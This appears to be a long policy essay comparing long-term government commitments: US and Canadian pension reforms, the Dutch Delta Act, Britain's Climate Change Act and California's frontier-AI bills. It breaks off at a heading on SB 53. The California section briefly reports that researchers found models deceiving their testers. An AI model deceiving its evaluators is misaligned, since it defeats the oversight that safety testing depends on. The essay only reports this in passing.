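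The commission's package closed only about two-thirds of the long-range deficit, so the House had to decide what to do about the rest. J. J. Pickle, a Texas Democrat, proposed raising the age for a full pension from 65 to 66 by 2009 and to 67 by 2027. His amendment passed by 228 votes to 202, with most Republicans in favour and most Democrats against. Claude Pepper, a Florida Democrat, proposed raising the payroll tax from 2010 instead, but his proposal lost by 296 votes to 132. Neither plan would have made anyone pay more before 2000. The first people who would have to wait until 67 were born in 1960 and were 22 or 23 when the House voted.

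The reform produced a large reserve, which peaked in 2008 at about three and a half times the programme's annual cost. But according to Jacobs, projections in 1983 showed the system remaining solvent until 2060, a quarter of a century later than the date now projected. The trustees have reported a 75-year deficit every year since 1984. Some critics argue that the surpluses, which the funds lent to the Treasury, made it easier for the government to borrow for other purposes, though Jacobs notes that others dispute this. If the critics are right, later governments spent part of the investment without changing the pension law.

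### Canada's reform of 1997

The Canada Pension Plan covers workers in every province except Quebec, which runs its own similar plan. Employees and employers share the contributions. The federal government and the provinces control the plan jointly, and major changes need approval from Parliament and from two-thirds of the provinces, containing two-thirds of the population. In the 1990s the law required federal and provincial finance ministers to review the plan's finances every five years.

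The Government of Canada (1985) estimated that the Canada Pension Plan fund would run out in about 2003 if contribution rates never rose. By 1991 the rate was rising every year, and ministers agreed that year to larger annual increases. In February 1995, the Department of Finance Canada's *Canada Pension Plan Actuarial Report Tabled* (1995) reported that the fund would still be exhausted by 2015 on the existing schedule of rates. The long-term cost would reach 14.2% of earnings in 2030, compared with a contribution rate of 5.4%. At the higher rate, an employee on the average wage would have contributed C$2,201 in 1994 instead of C$806, and the employer would have paid the same amount.

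Two years later the finance minister, Paul Martin, presented a draft law. The Department of Finance Canada's *Draft Legislation to Amend the Canada Pension Plan Tabled* (1997) explains that contributions would rise to 9.9% by 2003 and stay there. The reserve would grow from about two years of benefits to about five, and managers independent of the government would invest the new money in a range of securities.

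Early contributions can replace larger ones later because they earn returns in the meantime. At 4% a year above inflation, a dollar saved in 2000 would be worth about $3.20 in 2030. Benefit cuts also kept the contribution rate down. A later chief actuary, whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, told Parliament that the agreement reduced the growth of benefits by about 10% in the long term.

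Several features made the cost easier to accept. Existing pensioners lost nothing. The government froze the contribution exemption at the first $3,500 of earnings instead of letting it rise with wages, so workers would pay a little more each year without any change in the official rate. The old law would also have raised contributions to 10.1% by 2016, so the reform brought forward an increase that was already coming and in return offered workers a lower rate after 2016.

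Eight provinces supported the plan, but British Columbia and Saskatchewan did not join. The governing Liberals won a federal election in June 1997, between the announcement and the final vote in Parliament that December. In *Fixing the future*, Little (2008) treats the reform as one of Canada's great policy successes and stresses how much co-operation it took between governments that often quarrelled.

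### Jacobs's explanation

Voters may leave a government free to invest, but organised groups such as employers and unions influence how it uses that freedom, because they follow distant costs more closely than voters do. Jacobs argues that because these groups prefer to pass costs on, a group becomes willing to invest only when its opponents can block every attempt to shift the costs to them.

In Canada, Ontario's Progressive Conservative government, which had close ties to business, wanted benefit cuts and a 10% ceiling on contributions. Quebec's government, which had links to organised labour, rejected most cuts and wanted contributions to rise over time. Ontario and Quebec could each in effect veto a reform, so neither could make the other bear the whole cost. They settled on a contribution rate of 9.9%, just under Ontario's ceiling.

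The American reform of 1977 followed a similar course. Business groups wanted gradual benefit cuts, while Carter and liberal Democrats wanted to use general tax revenue, a larger share of which came from companies and the well-off. Each camp had enough allies in Congress to block the other. They accepted a higher payroll tax, which was neither camp's first choice, because the pension fund would otherwise have been unable to pay benefits.

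In Britain, by contrast, Margaret Thatcher's government proposed in the mid-1980s to phase out the state's earnings-related pension and make everyone save in a private or employer's scheme. This would have saved the state an estimated £26 billion a year by 2033, but many employers would have had to pay another 3% of earnings in payroll tax immediately. Employers objected, and their Conservative allies in the cabinet listened. The 1986 law instead halved future spending on the state scheme, mostly by reducing pensions for people who would retire decades later. Unions and welfare groups opposed the cuts but could not block them.

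| Reform | How close was the shortage? | What protected politicians from voters, according to Jacobs | Who could block a one-sided solution | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1977 | About a year | A visible crisis | Both camps in Congress | Higher taxes from 1979 |
| United States, 1983 | About three months | A visible crisis | Democratic House, Republican Senate and president | Immediate tax rises and benefit cuts, with a later retirement age after 2000 |
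| Britain, 1986 | No immediate shortage | A divided opposition | Nobody outside the government | Lower pensions for future retirees |
| Canada, 1997 | 18 years | A divided opposition | Ontario and Quebec | Contributions nearly doubled in six years |

Thatcher had a huge majority and was less vulnerable to voters than Carter or Reagan, yet her government invested the least. Her case supports Jacobs's warning that electoral safety alone is not enough to make governments invest for the long term.

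### Simpler explanations

Lower costs don't appear to explain why Canada acted sooner than the United States. Canada's contribution rate rose by more than four percentage points. In 2021 the American trustees estimated that an immediate rise of 3.36 points, from 12.40% to 15.76%, would keep Social Security solvent for 75 years. The comparison is rough because the two countries tax different portions of earnings. The Canadian rate started much lower and remained below the American one, which may have made the increase easier to accept.

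The need for agreement between the parties, another possible reason why American reform is harder, doesn't rule out investment, and in Jacobs's cases it encouraged it. Canada's reform also needed such agreement, because a Liberal federal government had to satisfy Ontario's Progressive Conservatives and the separatist Parti Québécois. The Americans reached agreement in 1983 under divided government.

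It can explain delay, however. When each side can block the other, both may wait until doing nothing becomes more painful than a compromise. American voters lose nothing from inaction until the fund is empty, whereas in Canada contributions kept rising if nothing was done, and ministers had to meet and review the plan. The American trustees must report to Congress every year, but Congress does not have to respond.

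Jacobs's theory explains the period since 1983 less well. The same groups can still block each other, yet Congress has passed no comparable reform. He would reply that politicians also need protection from voters, and that without a crisis they have had none. This reply is consistent with his theory, but the protection takes different forms in different cases, so the theory is hard to disprove with only four reforms. There was also some alarm in Canada. CUPE, a union of public employees, complained at the time that right-wing critics were taking the word "exhausted" to mean that the plan was bankrupt and should be abolished.

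A second Canadian proposal from the same period suggests that a divided opposition was not enough for a reform to pass. The Liberals tried to replace other payments to the elderly with a single Seniors Benefit that would have given more to people on low incomes, but they dropped it after both left and right attacked it. *Sustaining Public Pensions in Canada* (2003) contrasts this with the change in contributions, which fell most heavily on workers with below-average incomes but passed with little notice or controversy. Joint control, regular reviews and a contribution rate that was already rising probably explain Canada's early action better than unusually patient voters do.

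The Canadian investment has lasted, and politicians can now spend some of the gains. *Review of the 32nd Actuarial Report on the Canada Pension Plan*, from OSFI, the federal office that houses the chief actuary, gives 9.21% as the lowest contribution rate that would sustain the original plan between 2028 and 2033. Wealth Professional's *Chief actuary clears base CPP rate cut in Bill C-30* reports that a bill introduced in 2026 would cut the actual rate from 9.9% to 9.5%, benefiting workers starting in 2027. OSFI's *33rd Actuarial Report supplementing the Revised 32nd Actuarial Report* estimates that the cut would leave the plan's assets 8% lower by 2050 and 30% lower by 2100. The plan would still be sustainable on current assumptions, but with less room for error.

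### The shortage projected for 2032

The US Social Security trustees now expect the retirement fund to run out in the last quarter of 2032. From then on, income would cover 78% of retirement and survivors' benefits, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Board of Trustees* (2026). If Congress does nothing, benefits would automatically fall by 22%, with no vote required, and a pension of $2,000 a month would drop to $1,560.

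The previous year's report had put depletion one quarter later, in early 2033. Senators elected to full terms in November 2026 will serve until January 2033, so the shortage now falls in the final months of their terms, around the time they would be up for re-election. For House members elected in 2026, whose terms end in January 2029, it remains a long-range forecast. If senators treat pension taxes as they have treated trade bills, they will be most willing to act in 2027 and 2028 and least willing in the two years before the money runs out.

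Congress could also delay the shortfall until after their terms end. If it let the retirement fund use the disability fund's money, as it did in the early 1980s, both funds would run out in the third quarter of 2034, and Social Security could then pay 83% of benefits. Medicare's hospital fund could not help as it did in 1982, because it faces its own shortage in 2033, according to the Associated Press' *Social Security’s retirement trust fund faces a funding shortfall a year earlier* (2026).

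The most recent major change in the law, the tax act of July 2025, made the shortage worse. It extended lower income tax rates and gave people over 65 a temporary extra deduction, so pensioners pay less tax on their benefits. Voters received the tax cut straight away, but the trust funds will lose income for years because the 1983 reform gives them some of the tax on benefits.

Members of Congress have introduced bills to deal with the shortfall in every recent Congress, but the bills have different aims. According to Huston and Nuschler, some would restore solvency for 75 years or longer, others would extend it by only a few years, and some focus more on raising benefits. A 2021 bill from Representative Mike Gallagher and Senator Mitt Romney, both Republicans, would have set up committees to write rescue plans and decide who would pay, and guaranteed those plans a quick vote.

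When the 2026 report came out, Social Security's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, urged lawmakers to work with his agency and said it was eliminating waste and fraud. He proposed no tax rise or benefit cut. The programme's entire administrative budget in 2025 was $7 billion, less than 5% of that year's $160 billion shortfall.

A pension deadline that falls within an official's term gives her a reason to act that a flood forecast does not, because every pensioner would notice a smaller payment and know whom to blame. In 1983 that prospect led both parties to accept immediate costs, but only after Congress had used up its temporary fixes. The same Congress put off any change to the retirement age until after 2000.

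In 2021 the Social Security trustees estimated that if Congress waited until the 2034 deadline to act, the tax rise needed for 75 years of solvency would grow from 3.36 to 4.20 percentage points. If Congress relied on benefit cuts instead, the cuts needed would grow from 21% to 26%.

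## Dutch flood law and British climate law: binding later governments

American law does not force Congress to repair Social Security before its fund is empty. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom have each passed a law that works as a commitment device, meant to press later governments to act on a much longer-range forecast. The Dutch law deals with rising seas, and the British law deals with a warming climate.

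A commitment device is useful if it lowers the risk that a successor undoes the policy. If there were an 80% chance that the next government would stop paying for upkeep, the $1 billion flood defences in the worked example would be worth only about $0.91 billion. A law that reduced the chance to 50% would raise their value to about $1.3 billion, more than the defences cost. A commitment device can therefore justify an investment even if later governments ignore it half the time.

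### From the 1953 flood to a forecast for 2100

On the night of January 31, 1953, a North Sea storm broke through dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands, and the flood killed 1,836 people. Government engineers had known for years that many of the dikes were too low, but other spending had come first. Within three weeks, the government appointed a group of experts, the Delta Committee. Its advice led to the Delta Works, a system of dams and storm barriers that the country finished in 1997.

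A second Delta Committee reported in 2008. This time there had been no recent Dutch disaster, although Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans, a low-lying city in a rich country, three years earlier. The committee advised the government to prepare for the sea to rise by 0.65 to 1.3 metres by 2100, and by two to four metres by 2200, counting the sinking of the land. By its estimate, the proposals would cost €1.2–1.6 billion a year until 2050. Taxpayers would start paying almost at once, though much of the benefit would go to people not yet born.

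The forecast was open to dispute. The Dutch weather institute's scenarios at the time gave a sea-level rise of 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, and the committee had deliberately looked at the upper end of what scientists thought plausible. The government could act before the dispute was settled because, under the programme that followed, officials review the strategy every six years and can speed up or slow down the work as the evidence changes.

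### The commissioner, the fund and the yearly programme

The Dutch parliament passed the Delta Act in 2011, and it took effect the following year. The act created a commissioner, a fund and a programme that the government must update every year.

The delta commissioner leads the work of the national government, provinces, municipalities and regional water authorities. He is independent of the ministry but has no power to spend money or give orders. His influence comes from a fixed yearly procedure in which he proposes what to build and when, and the infrastructure minister must send the proposal to parliament. The minister does this on budget day in September and includes the cabinet's response, so a cabinet that wants to ignore a long-range forecast has to explain itself in public every year.

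The cabinet can still give a mild answer under this procedure. In 2025 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, asked it to examine how the country would pay for the work in the long term. In its reply, printed with the 2026 edition of the Deltaprogramma, the cabinet agreed that the costs would grow and promised an exploratory study.

The Delta Fund holds national money for water projects. Its 2026 budget (Staatsblad, *Vastgestelde begrotingsstaat van het Deltafonds (J) voor het jaar 2026*, 2026) allows about €1.92 billion of spending, including €613 million for investment in flood safety and €487 million for running, maintaining and renewing existing works. Keeping this money in a separate fund makes it harder for a finance minister to use it for schools or tax cuts, but parliament still votes on the budget every year and can reduce it.

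In the 2025 budget, the fund's planning period ran only to 2038, while the programme's main goals are for 2050. Any estimate of the money available up to 2050 assumes that several later governments will keep extending the fund.

Dutch regional water authorities, some of which date from the Middle Ages, have elected boards and raise their own taxes. They share the cost of strengthening the main dikes with the national government, so a cut in the national budget does not stop all the work. Residents of the hilly south-east help to pay for dikes on the coast.

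### Safety standards stated as probabilities

A promise to keep the country safe is easy to weaken because nobody can say exactly when a government has broken it. Dutch law instead sets a limit on the probability of a flood.

The approach goes back to the first Delta Committee, for which the mathematician David van Dantzig calculated how high a dike should be. In a simplified version of his method, the best height makes this sum as small as possible:

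k × x + V × p / δ

The first term is the cost of raising the dike by x metres at a price of k per metre. The second is the expected damage from all future floods. V is the damage one flood would do, p is the yearly chance of a flood after the dike has been raised, and δ is the discount rate. If each extra metre makes a flood ten times less likely, the sum is smallest when

p = k × δ / (2.3 × V)

If raising a dike by a metre costs €100 million, a flood would do €20 billion of damage and the discount rate is 3%, the best standard is about one flood in 15,000 years. If the damage would be only €2 billion, the best standard is about one flood in 1,500 years.

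Under the same formula, an official who counted only the damage expected in a four-year term would accept a flood about once in 1,800 years in the richer area, roughly eight times the risk she would accept if she also counted later damage. She would still build a dike, but it would be nearly a metre too low, and voters could not tell by looking at it.

The early standards set the water level a dike had to withstand. For the most populated part of the coast, this was a level expected once in 10,000 years. Since 2017, the law has set a maximum chance of flooding for each stretch of dike. Its goal is that by 2050 everyone behind the dikes will have a yearly chance of dying in a flood of no more than 1 in 100,000.

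That chance depends on the dike, on evacuation, and on how deadly a flood would be. If half the residents would leave in time and a flood would kill 1% of those who stayed, the yearly chance of a flood must be no more than 1 in 500. Where evacuation is harder or the water would rise faster, the dike has to be stronger. The standard can also be stricter than base protection requires where there could be many victims or great economic damage.

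### Rising costs and the cuts of 2026

The standards have made the shortfall easy to measure. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* puts progress towards base protection at 82%, compared with about 75% in 2014. At that average pace, the country would reach its 2050 goal around 2053. This estimate is rough because finishing one dike can protect a whole region at once.

In 2014 the Dutch government estimated that 1,500 kilometres of flood defences needed strengthening, but by 2023 the figure was about 2,000 kilometres, according to NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023). The government had set aside €12.6 billion for this work until 2050 but expected it to cost between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion.

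The Delta Programme expects a total budget of about €29 billion between 2015 and 2050 and total costs of about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion, which leaves a gap of about €9 billion. An earlier estimate, in the programme's *Delta Fund*, put the gap at only €3.4 billion. It has widened because the forecast cost has grown much faster than the budget.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Concerns about Freshwater* (2026) examined measures against water shortages from the programme's first phase, which ran from 2015 to 2021. Nearly three-quarters of them fell behind schedule, and the delayed ones almost always cost more than planned. Measures on the main rivers, lakes and canals were three years late on average. The court also criticised the minister for giving too little direction, which suggests that a commissioner and a fund cannot replace a minister who pushes the work forward.

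In March 2026, two ministers told parliament that the Delta Fund and the separate fund for roads and railways together faced more than €80 billion of unfunded needs and risks. Their letter, *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), reports that the government could not start replacing the pumps and sluices at IJmuiden, which discharge water from a large part of the country into the sea. It also reports that the funds had lost part of their usual adjustment for rising prices. Without the full adjustment, the same sum pays for less work each year, so a government can weaken a dedicated fund without taking money out of it.

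The letter also gives some evidence that the funds offer protection. The ministers wrote that they had little room to move money between projects because much of it was already under contract or tied to legal requirements.

They used some of that room on October 16, 2026, when they paused a series of construction projects to pay for maintenance. They also cut spending on water quality and drought, and Dagblad010's *Karremans bezweert gepauzeerde projecten later weer te hervatten* (2026) reports that the regional water authorities would have to take over many of those projects. One cut was to a programme to restore nature in the country's large lakes, rivers and estuaries. According to a member of parliament's question, printed with the minister's reply in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering* (Karremans, 2026), the government would move €567 million from this programme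 to repairing concrete structures, starting in 2033.

The date fits the theory of electoral short-termism, since the country will hold at least one general election before then and few voters will miss the money now. But maintaining locks and barriers is also prevention and brings a minister little credit, so the reallocation does not simply favour the present over the future. Infrastructure minister Vincent Karremans at first insisted that the paused projects would resume later. Dagblad010's *Karremans* (2026) reports that in November he would not confirm this to parliament and said that further such moves would be necessary.

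Dike strengthening, the most visible form of protection and the one with the clearest legal standard, has so far lost less funding than nature and fresh water. The flood-safety budget for 2027 did fall by €260 million, but mainly because the government had brought €225 million forward to 2026 after the dike programme used its whole budget for 2025.

Verdaas delivered the second six-yearly review in September 2026, which found that the climate was changing faster than expected and that staying on the present course was "not an option". DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that water spending by all levels of government needs to rise from just over €11 billion a year, about 1% of national output, to at least 2%. The cuts came five weeks later. The Delta Act ensured that the cabinet received the forecast but could not force it to fund the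 work.

### The Climate Change Act 2008

The British law relies on targets rather than a fund. The Climate Change Act originally required the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below 1990 levels by 2050. In 2019, Theresa May's Conservative government raised this to 100%, or net zero, which allows some emissions if the country removes an equal amount from the air.

A target for 2050 alone would place few demands on a minister who leaves office in 2012. The Act therefore divides the period up to 2050 into five-year carbon budgets, each a legal limit on total emissions. Parliament has to approve each budget about 12 years before it begins, so that companies can plan power stations and car factories around it. The government that sets a budget will probably not have to meet it, so ministers can accept a strict limit and leave the unpopular measures to a later government, much as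 American politicians put off a higher retirement age until after 2000.

Three features of the Act work against this. The government must publish policies for meeting the budgets it has set. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on whether policies are on track. The government must then reply, and if it sets a budget that differs from the committee's recommendation, it must explain why.

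The courts can also intervene. In 2022, the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful because it did not explain in enough detail how its policies would meet the sixth carbon budget. The government published a new plan, which the court also found unlawful in 2024. The court required ministers to produce more credible plans but left the choice of policies to them.

### Whether the Act changed policy

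British emissions are now about half their 1990 level, and the country met its first three carbon budgets. This is weak evidence that the Act worked. Emissions were already falling before 2008, a deep recession helped with the first budget, and much of the later fall came from closing coal-fired power stations. European pollution rules and a British carbon tax, neither of which the Act created, made coal less profitable.

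Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, then at the London School of Economics, interviewed people from government, Parliament, business and campaign groups about the Act's influence. The interviewees said it had kept climate change on the agenda and helped policymakers plan further ahead, particularly in electricity. But many of them had worked with the Act and had reasons to think well of it.

In a wider comparison of 133 countries, Eskander and Fankhauser found that each new climate law reduced carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by about 0.8% a year in its first three years and 1.8% a year after that. These are averages for laws of many kinds, and countries that pass more climate laws may also be more willing to cut emissions. The result makes it plausible that the British Act had some effect, but doesn't show how large it was.

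The Act has been better at protecting targets than at protecting the policies needed to meet them. In 2015, the government cancelled a £1 billion competition to fund carbon capture at power stations and dropped a plan to make all new homes zero-carbon. In 2023, Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, a delay Labour later reversed. Neither government repealed a carbon budget. In November 2026, the Climate Change Committee's *Carbon budgets, targets and progress* warned that weakening the rules on electric car sales would endanger the targets and raise the cost of living. Ministers can relax requirements for motorists or builders while still supporting a target for 2050, and the main penalty is a critical report.

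### The seventh carbon budget and the pledge to repeal

The seventh carbon budget covers 2038 to 2042. Miliband (2026), the energy secretary's statement to Parliament, sets it at 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. This is about 107 million tonnes a year, or 87% less than in 1990. The committee recommended the same figure in February 2025.

The Commons approved the carbon budget on June 24, 2026, by 238 votes to 94, according to CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042*. The Act required MPs to vote by June 30. At least two general elections will take place before the budget begins, so most of the MPs who voted for it will never have to defend the measures it requires.

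The vote was far more divided than in 2008, when MPs approved the Act itself by 463 votes to three. The agreement still held when both Houses approved a 57% cut by 2032 under a Conservative government (Cuff, *Parliament formally approves fifth carbon budget*). In 2026, Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported the new budget, while the Conservatives and Reform UK opposed it (Holder, *'A decisive moment': MPs back new 2040 climate target*).

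The Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act if her party won a majority at the next election, due by August 2029. She argued that the targets made energy more expensive. Ward (2025) disputes her case in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, and Theresa May also criticised the pledge. A Conservative MP, Andrew Bowie, was due to propose repeal in the Commons on September 2, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026). Such motions give a member ten minutes to argue for a bill. They very rarely lead to a law, but they record a party's position.

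The government has responded by stressing benefits that voters might notice sooner than a cooler climate. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, it estimates that its climate goals will bring a net benefit of £865 billion compared with having no net zero policy, or £1,035 billion if fuel prices stay high. It also expects savings of £445 billion on imported fossil fuels by 2050. These figures are themselves long-range forecasts that depend on fuel and technology prices decades ahead, so a voter who distrusts the climate target has little reason to trust them.

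Repeal would remove the budgets, the duty to plan for them and the committee's legal role, but it would not undo everything built under them. Many wind and solar farms have contracts that guarantee a price for their electricity for 15 years or more, and their owners could demand compensation if a new government broke them. An official who fears that a successor will reverse the policy may therefore achieve more by signing contracts than by setting another target.

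### Why the Dutch commitment has kept wider support

| | Dutch Delta Act | British Climate Change Act |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered disaster | The 1953 flood, with later reminders | No single disaster |
| Where the benefits fall | Mostly in the Netherlands | Spread across the world |
| Party agreement in 2026 | From the left to the far right | Split between left and right |
| Dedicated money | A national fund and regional water taxes | None |
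| Main threat | Costs rising faster than the budget | Weak policies and possible repeal |

The memory of the 1953 flood probably helped the Dutch law, but memory alone is not enough. The same storm killed about 300 people in England and led to the Thames Barrier in London, yet it did not settle British arguments over emissions. Memories also fade, and the Dutch have had newer reminders. High rivers forced about 250,000 people from their homes in 1995, and a flood badly damaged parts of the southern province of Limburg in 2021.

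Where the benefits fall seems to matter more. A Dutch dike protects the people behind it whatever other countries do. Britain produces less than 1% of the world's emissions, so its cuts can do little for the British climate unless larger countries make cuts too. A voter may accept the forecast and still doubt that a British target will do much to limit warming.

The same Dutch parties vote on both flood protection and climate policy. On March 24, 2026, parties from GroenLinks-PvdA on the left to Geert Wilders's PVV on the far right approved the Delta Fund's budget, as Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Begroting Deltafonds 2026* (2026) records. Yet the PVV, whose voters rely on the same dikes as everyone else, had promised in its 2023 manifesto to scrap the Dutch climate law. National culture or unusually patient Dutch voters are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the difference between the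 Dutch and British laws.

Dedicated money has helped to a limited extent by giving contractors, regional authorities and towns specific funding to defend, as the American prevention grants did for the mayor of Highlands, New Jersey, but it has not kept the budget in line with the forecast. Agreement between parties can even make neglect easier, because no large party gains much by attacking the government over a gap that all of them have allowed to grow.

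Israel's Commission for Future Generations had none of these protections. It had no fund, no project under construction and no group of voters who would notice if it closed. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created it in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could demand information from public bodies, give an opinion on bills that might harm later generations, and ask for time to prepare that opinion, which in practice could delay a vote. The politicians he slowed down also decided whether his office survived. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post. Members complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. The Dutch commissioner has less power to obstruct parliament, which may be one reason the post has lasted longer.

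### The objection to binding later voters

Commitment devices raise a democratic objection. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should lapse after 19 years, because one generation has no right to govern the next. The voters of 2038 will know more than today's MPs about the climate, the cost of clean energy and what other countries have done, and they may have more urgent needs. On this view, a parliament that sets their carbon budget in 2026 takes a decision that belongs to them and gives influence to unelected experts and judges.

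The usual reply is that both laws are ordinary statutes, which a later parliament can repeal by a simple majority. Under British constitutional doctrine, a parliament cannot bind its successors any more strongly than this. A government that wants to abandon the Climate Change Act has to announce and defend the decision and hold a vote. Badenoch's pledge shows that voters can still choose to support this. Both laws are much easier to undo than Canada's pension agreement, which the federal government cannot change without the consent of most provinces.

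This reply is legally sound, but it understates how much a statute can bind later governments in practice. By 2038, companies will have built factories and power lines on the assumption that the budgets will stand, and reversing course will cost more than it would today. However, roads, armies and public debt also limit later governments' choices, and few people think that governments should avoid them for that reason.

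Inaction also limits later voters. The barrier that protects Rotterdam from storm surges will reach the end of its life in the second half of this century, and the delta commissioner wants preparations for its replacement to start now. If they don't, voters in 2070 cannot go back and start them earlier. But those voters could cancel a half-finished barrier they no longer wanted and lose only the money already spent. This asymmetry favours acting early when a project takes decades and the harm from being late is severe. It is a weaker argument for any particular carbon budget, because people who accept the forecast can still reasonably disagree about how fast to cut emissions.

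A law that any majority can repeal gives little protection when the parties disagree, which is when an investment most needs it. Requiring a two-thirds vote would protect it better, but would also let a minority keep a mistaken policy in place. The Dutch and British parliaments both chose laws that a simple majority can repeal, and relied on publicity for further protection. Publicity works better against repeal than against small cuts. A party's promise to abolish the Climate Change Act will be front-page news, whereas moving €567 million out of a nature budget for 2033 prompted questions from a member of parliament and is unlikely to decide many votes.

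## California's bills on catastrophic AI risk, 2024 to 2026

When California's legislators took up the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024, they had only forecasts to act on, whereas the Dutch parliament had passed the Delta Act after a flood. No AI system had caused mass casualties, and experts disagreed about whether one ever would. The legislature still passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a weaker law, SB 53, a year later. Because the same governor made both decisions, the case helps to separate electoral short-termism from other reasons for not acting on a long-range forecast.

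### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The final text applied to AI models whose training took more than 10^26 basic calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Few models, if any, had passed both thresholds in 2024, so the bill mainly concerned systems that companies had not yet built. From 2027, a state agency could change the calculation threshold but not the $100 million threshold.

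The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity too, but excluded harm where the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

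Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build a way to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm, and the bill would have banned release if the risk was "unreasonable". From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and they would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the detailed regulations.

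The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. Courts could also have awarded damages.

The bill was therefore a policy investment with an unusual division of costs. A handful of companies would have paid immediately to lower the public's risk of a disaster at some unknown date, and hardly any voters would have noticed a cost. The Assembly passed it on August 28, 2024, by an initial count of 41 to 9 (Fortune, 2024), and the Senate gave final approval the next day.

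### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) still agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047's method. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, so a large model would face strict rules even for trivial tasks. He also wrote that the bill might hold back useful innovation and that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

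Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, answered the message line by line on his blog, thezvi. He argued that SB 1047 mostly just required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. His summary covers much of the bill but leaves out the audits, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the penalties, which were the parts most likely to cost a company money.

### What the polls showed

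Most polls found support for the bill, though the results depended heavily on wording. In a July 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules on AI, 52% of Californians wanted Newsom to sign the bill (AIPI, 2024). Asked how state legislators should vote, 47% said for the bill, 15% said against and 38% were unsure. David Binder Research found 77% support among likely voters, rising to 82% after they read a description of the bill's main provisions. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported 80% support among registered voters nationwide, but that organisation had co-sponsored the bill and paid for the poll.

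In the opponents' own poll, 46% of likely voters opposed the bill and 28% supported it. In *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (2024), Garrison Lovely accused the industry of using a push poll, a survey designed to persuade respondents while appearing to measure their opinion.

The best evidence of voters' views on SB 1047 comes from a survey whose wording AIPI agreed on with an economist who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten California voters were in favour. Still, many of them had probably never heard of the bill before the interviewer described it. As with disaster prevention, their support might not have affected how they voted.

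### The expert report on acting before harm occurs

In place of the bill, Newsom asked three experts to advise him: the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill, but it rejected the idea that a government needs to see harm before it regulates. It pointed out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. It also counted simulations, laboratory tests and the history of other technologies as evidence.

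The report's main historical case is the internet. Researchers were warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread by itself and compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Officials prosecuted him but left the underlying design alone, and once the internet had become a commercial network the flaws were very hard to remove. The report argues that early rules are valuable because early choices are hard to reverse. It makes a similar argument about delay using climate policy. It cites the British government's Stern Review, which estimated the long-term cost of inaction at 5% to 20% of economic output a year and the cost of cutting emissions at about 1%.

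These examples all involve warnings that turned out to be right. A fairer test would also include confident warnings about technologies that proved harmless, which the report does not count. Nobody has produced an equivalent of the Stern figures for AI either. Physicists understood nuclear weapons well enough to calculate the blast, but Bommasani and colleagues accept that the evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of human control is incomplete. They write that some experts think society-wide harm is decades away and others think it could come within months.

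Their recommendations suit that level of doubt, because a planner who was unsure whether to believe a forecast would first want better information if it cost little. They wanted companies to publish their safety practices, outsiders to test the companies' claims, the law to protect employees who report dangers, and the state to collect incident reports.

The report also describes how much had changed in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of their field. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of causing mass casualties. Researchers had also found more cases of models deceiving their testers.

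### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

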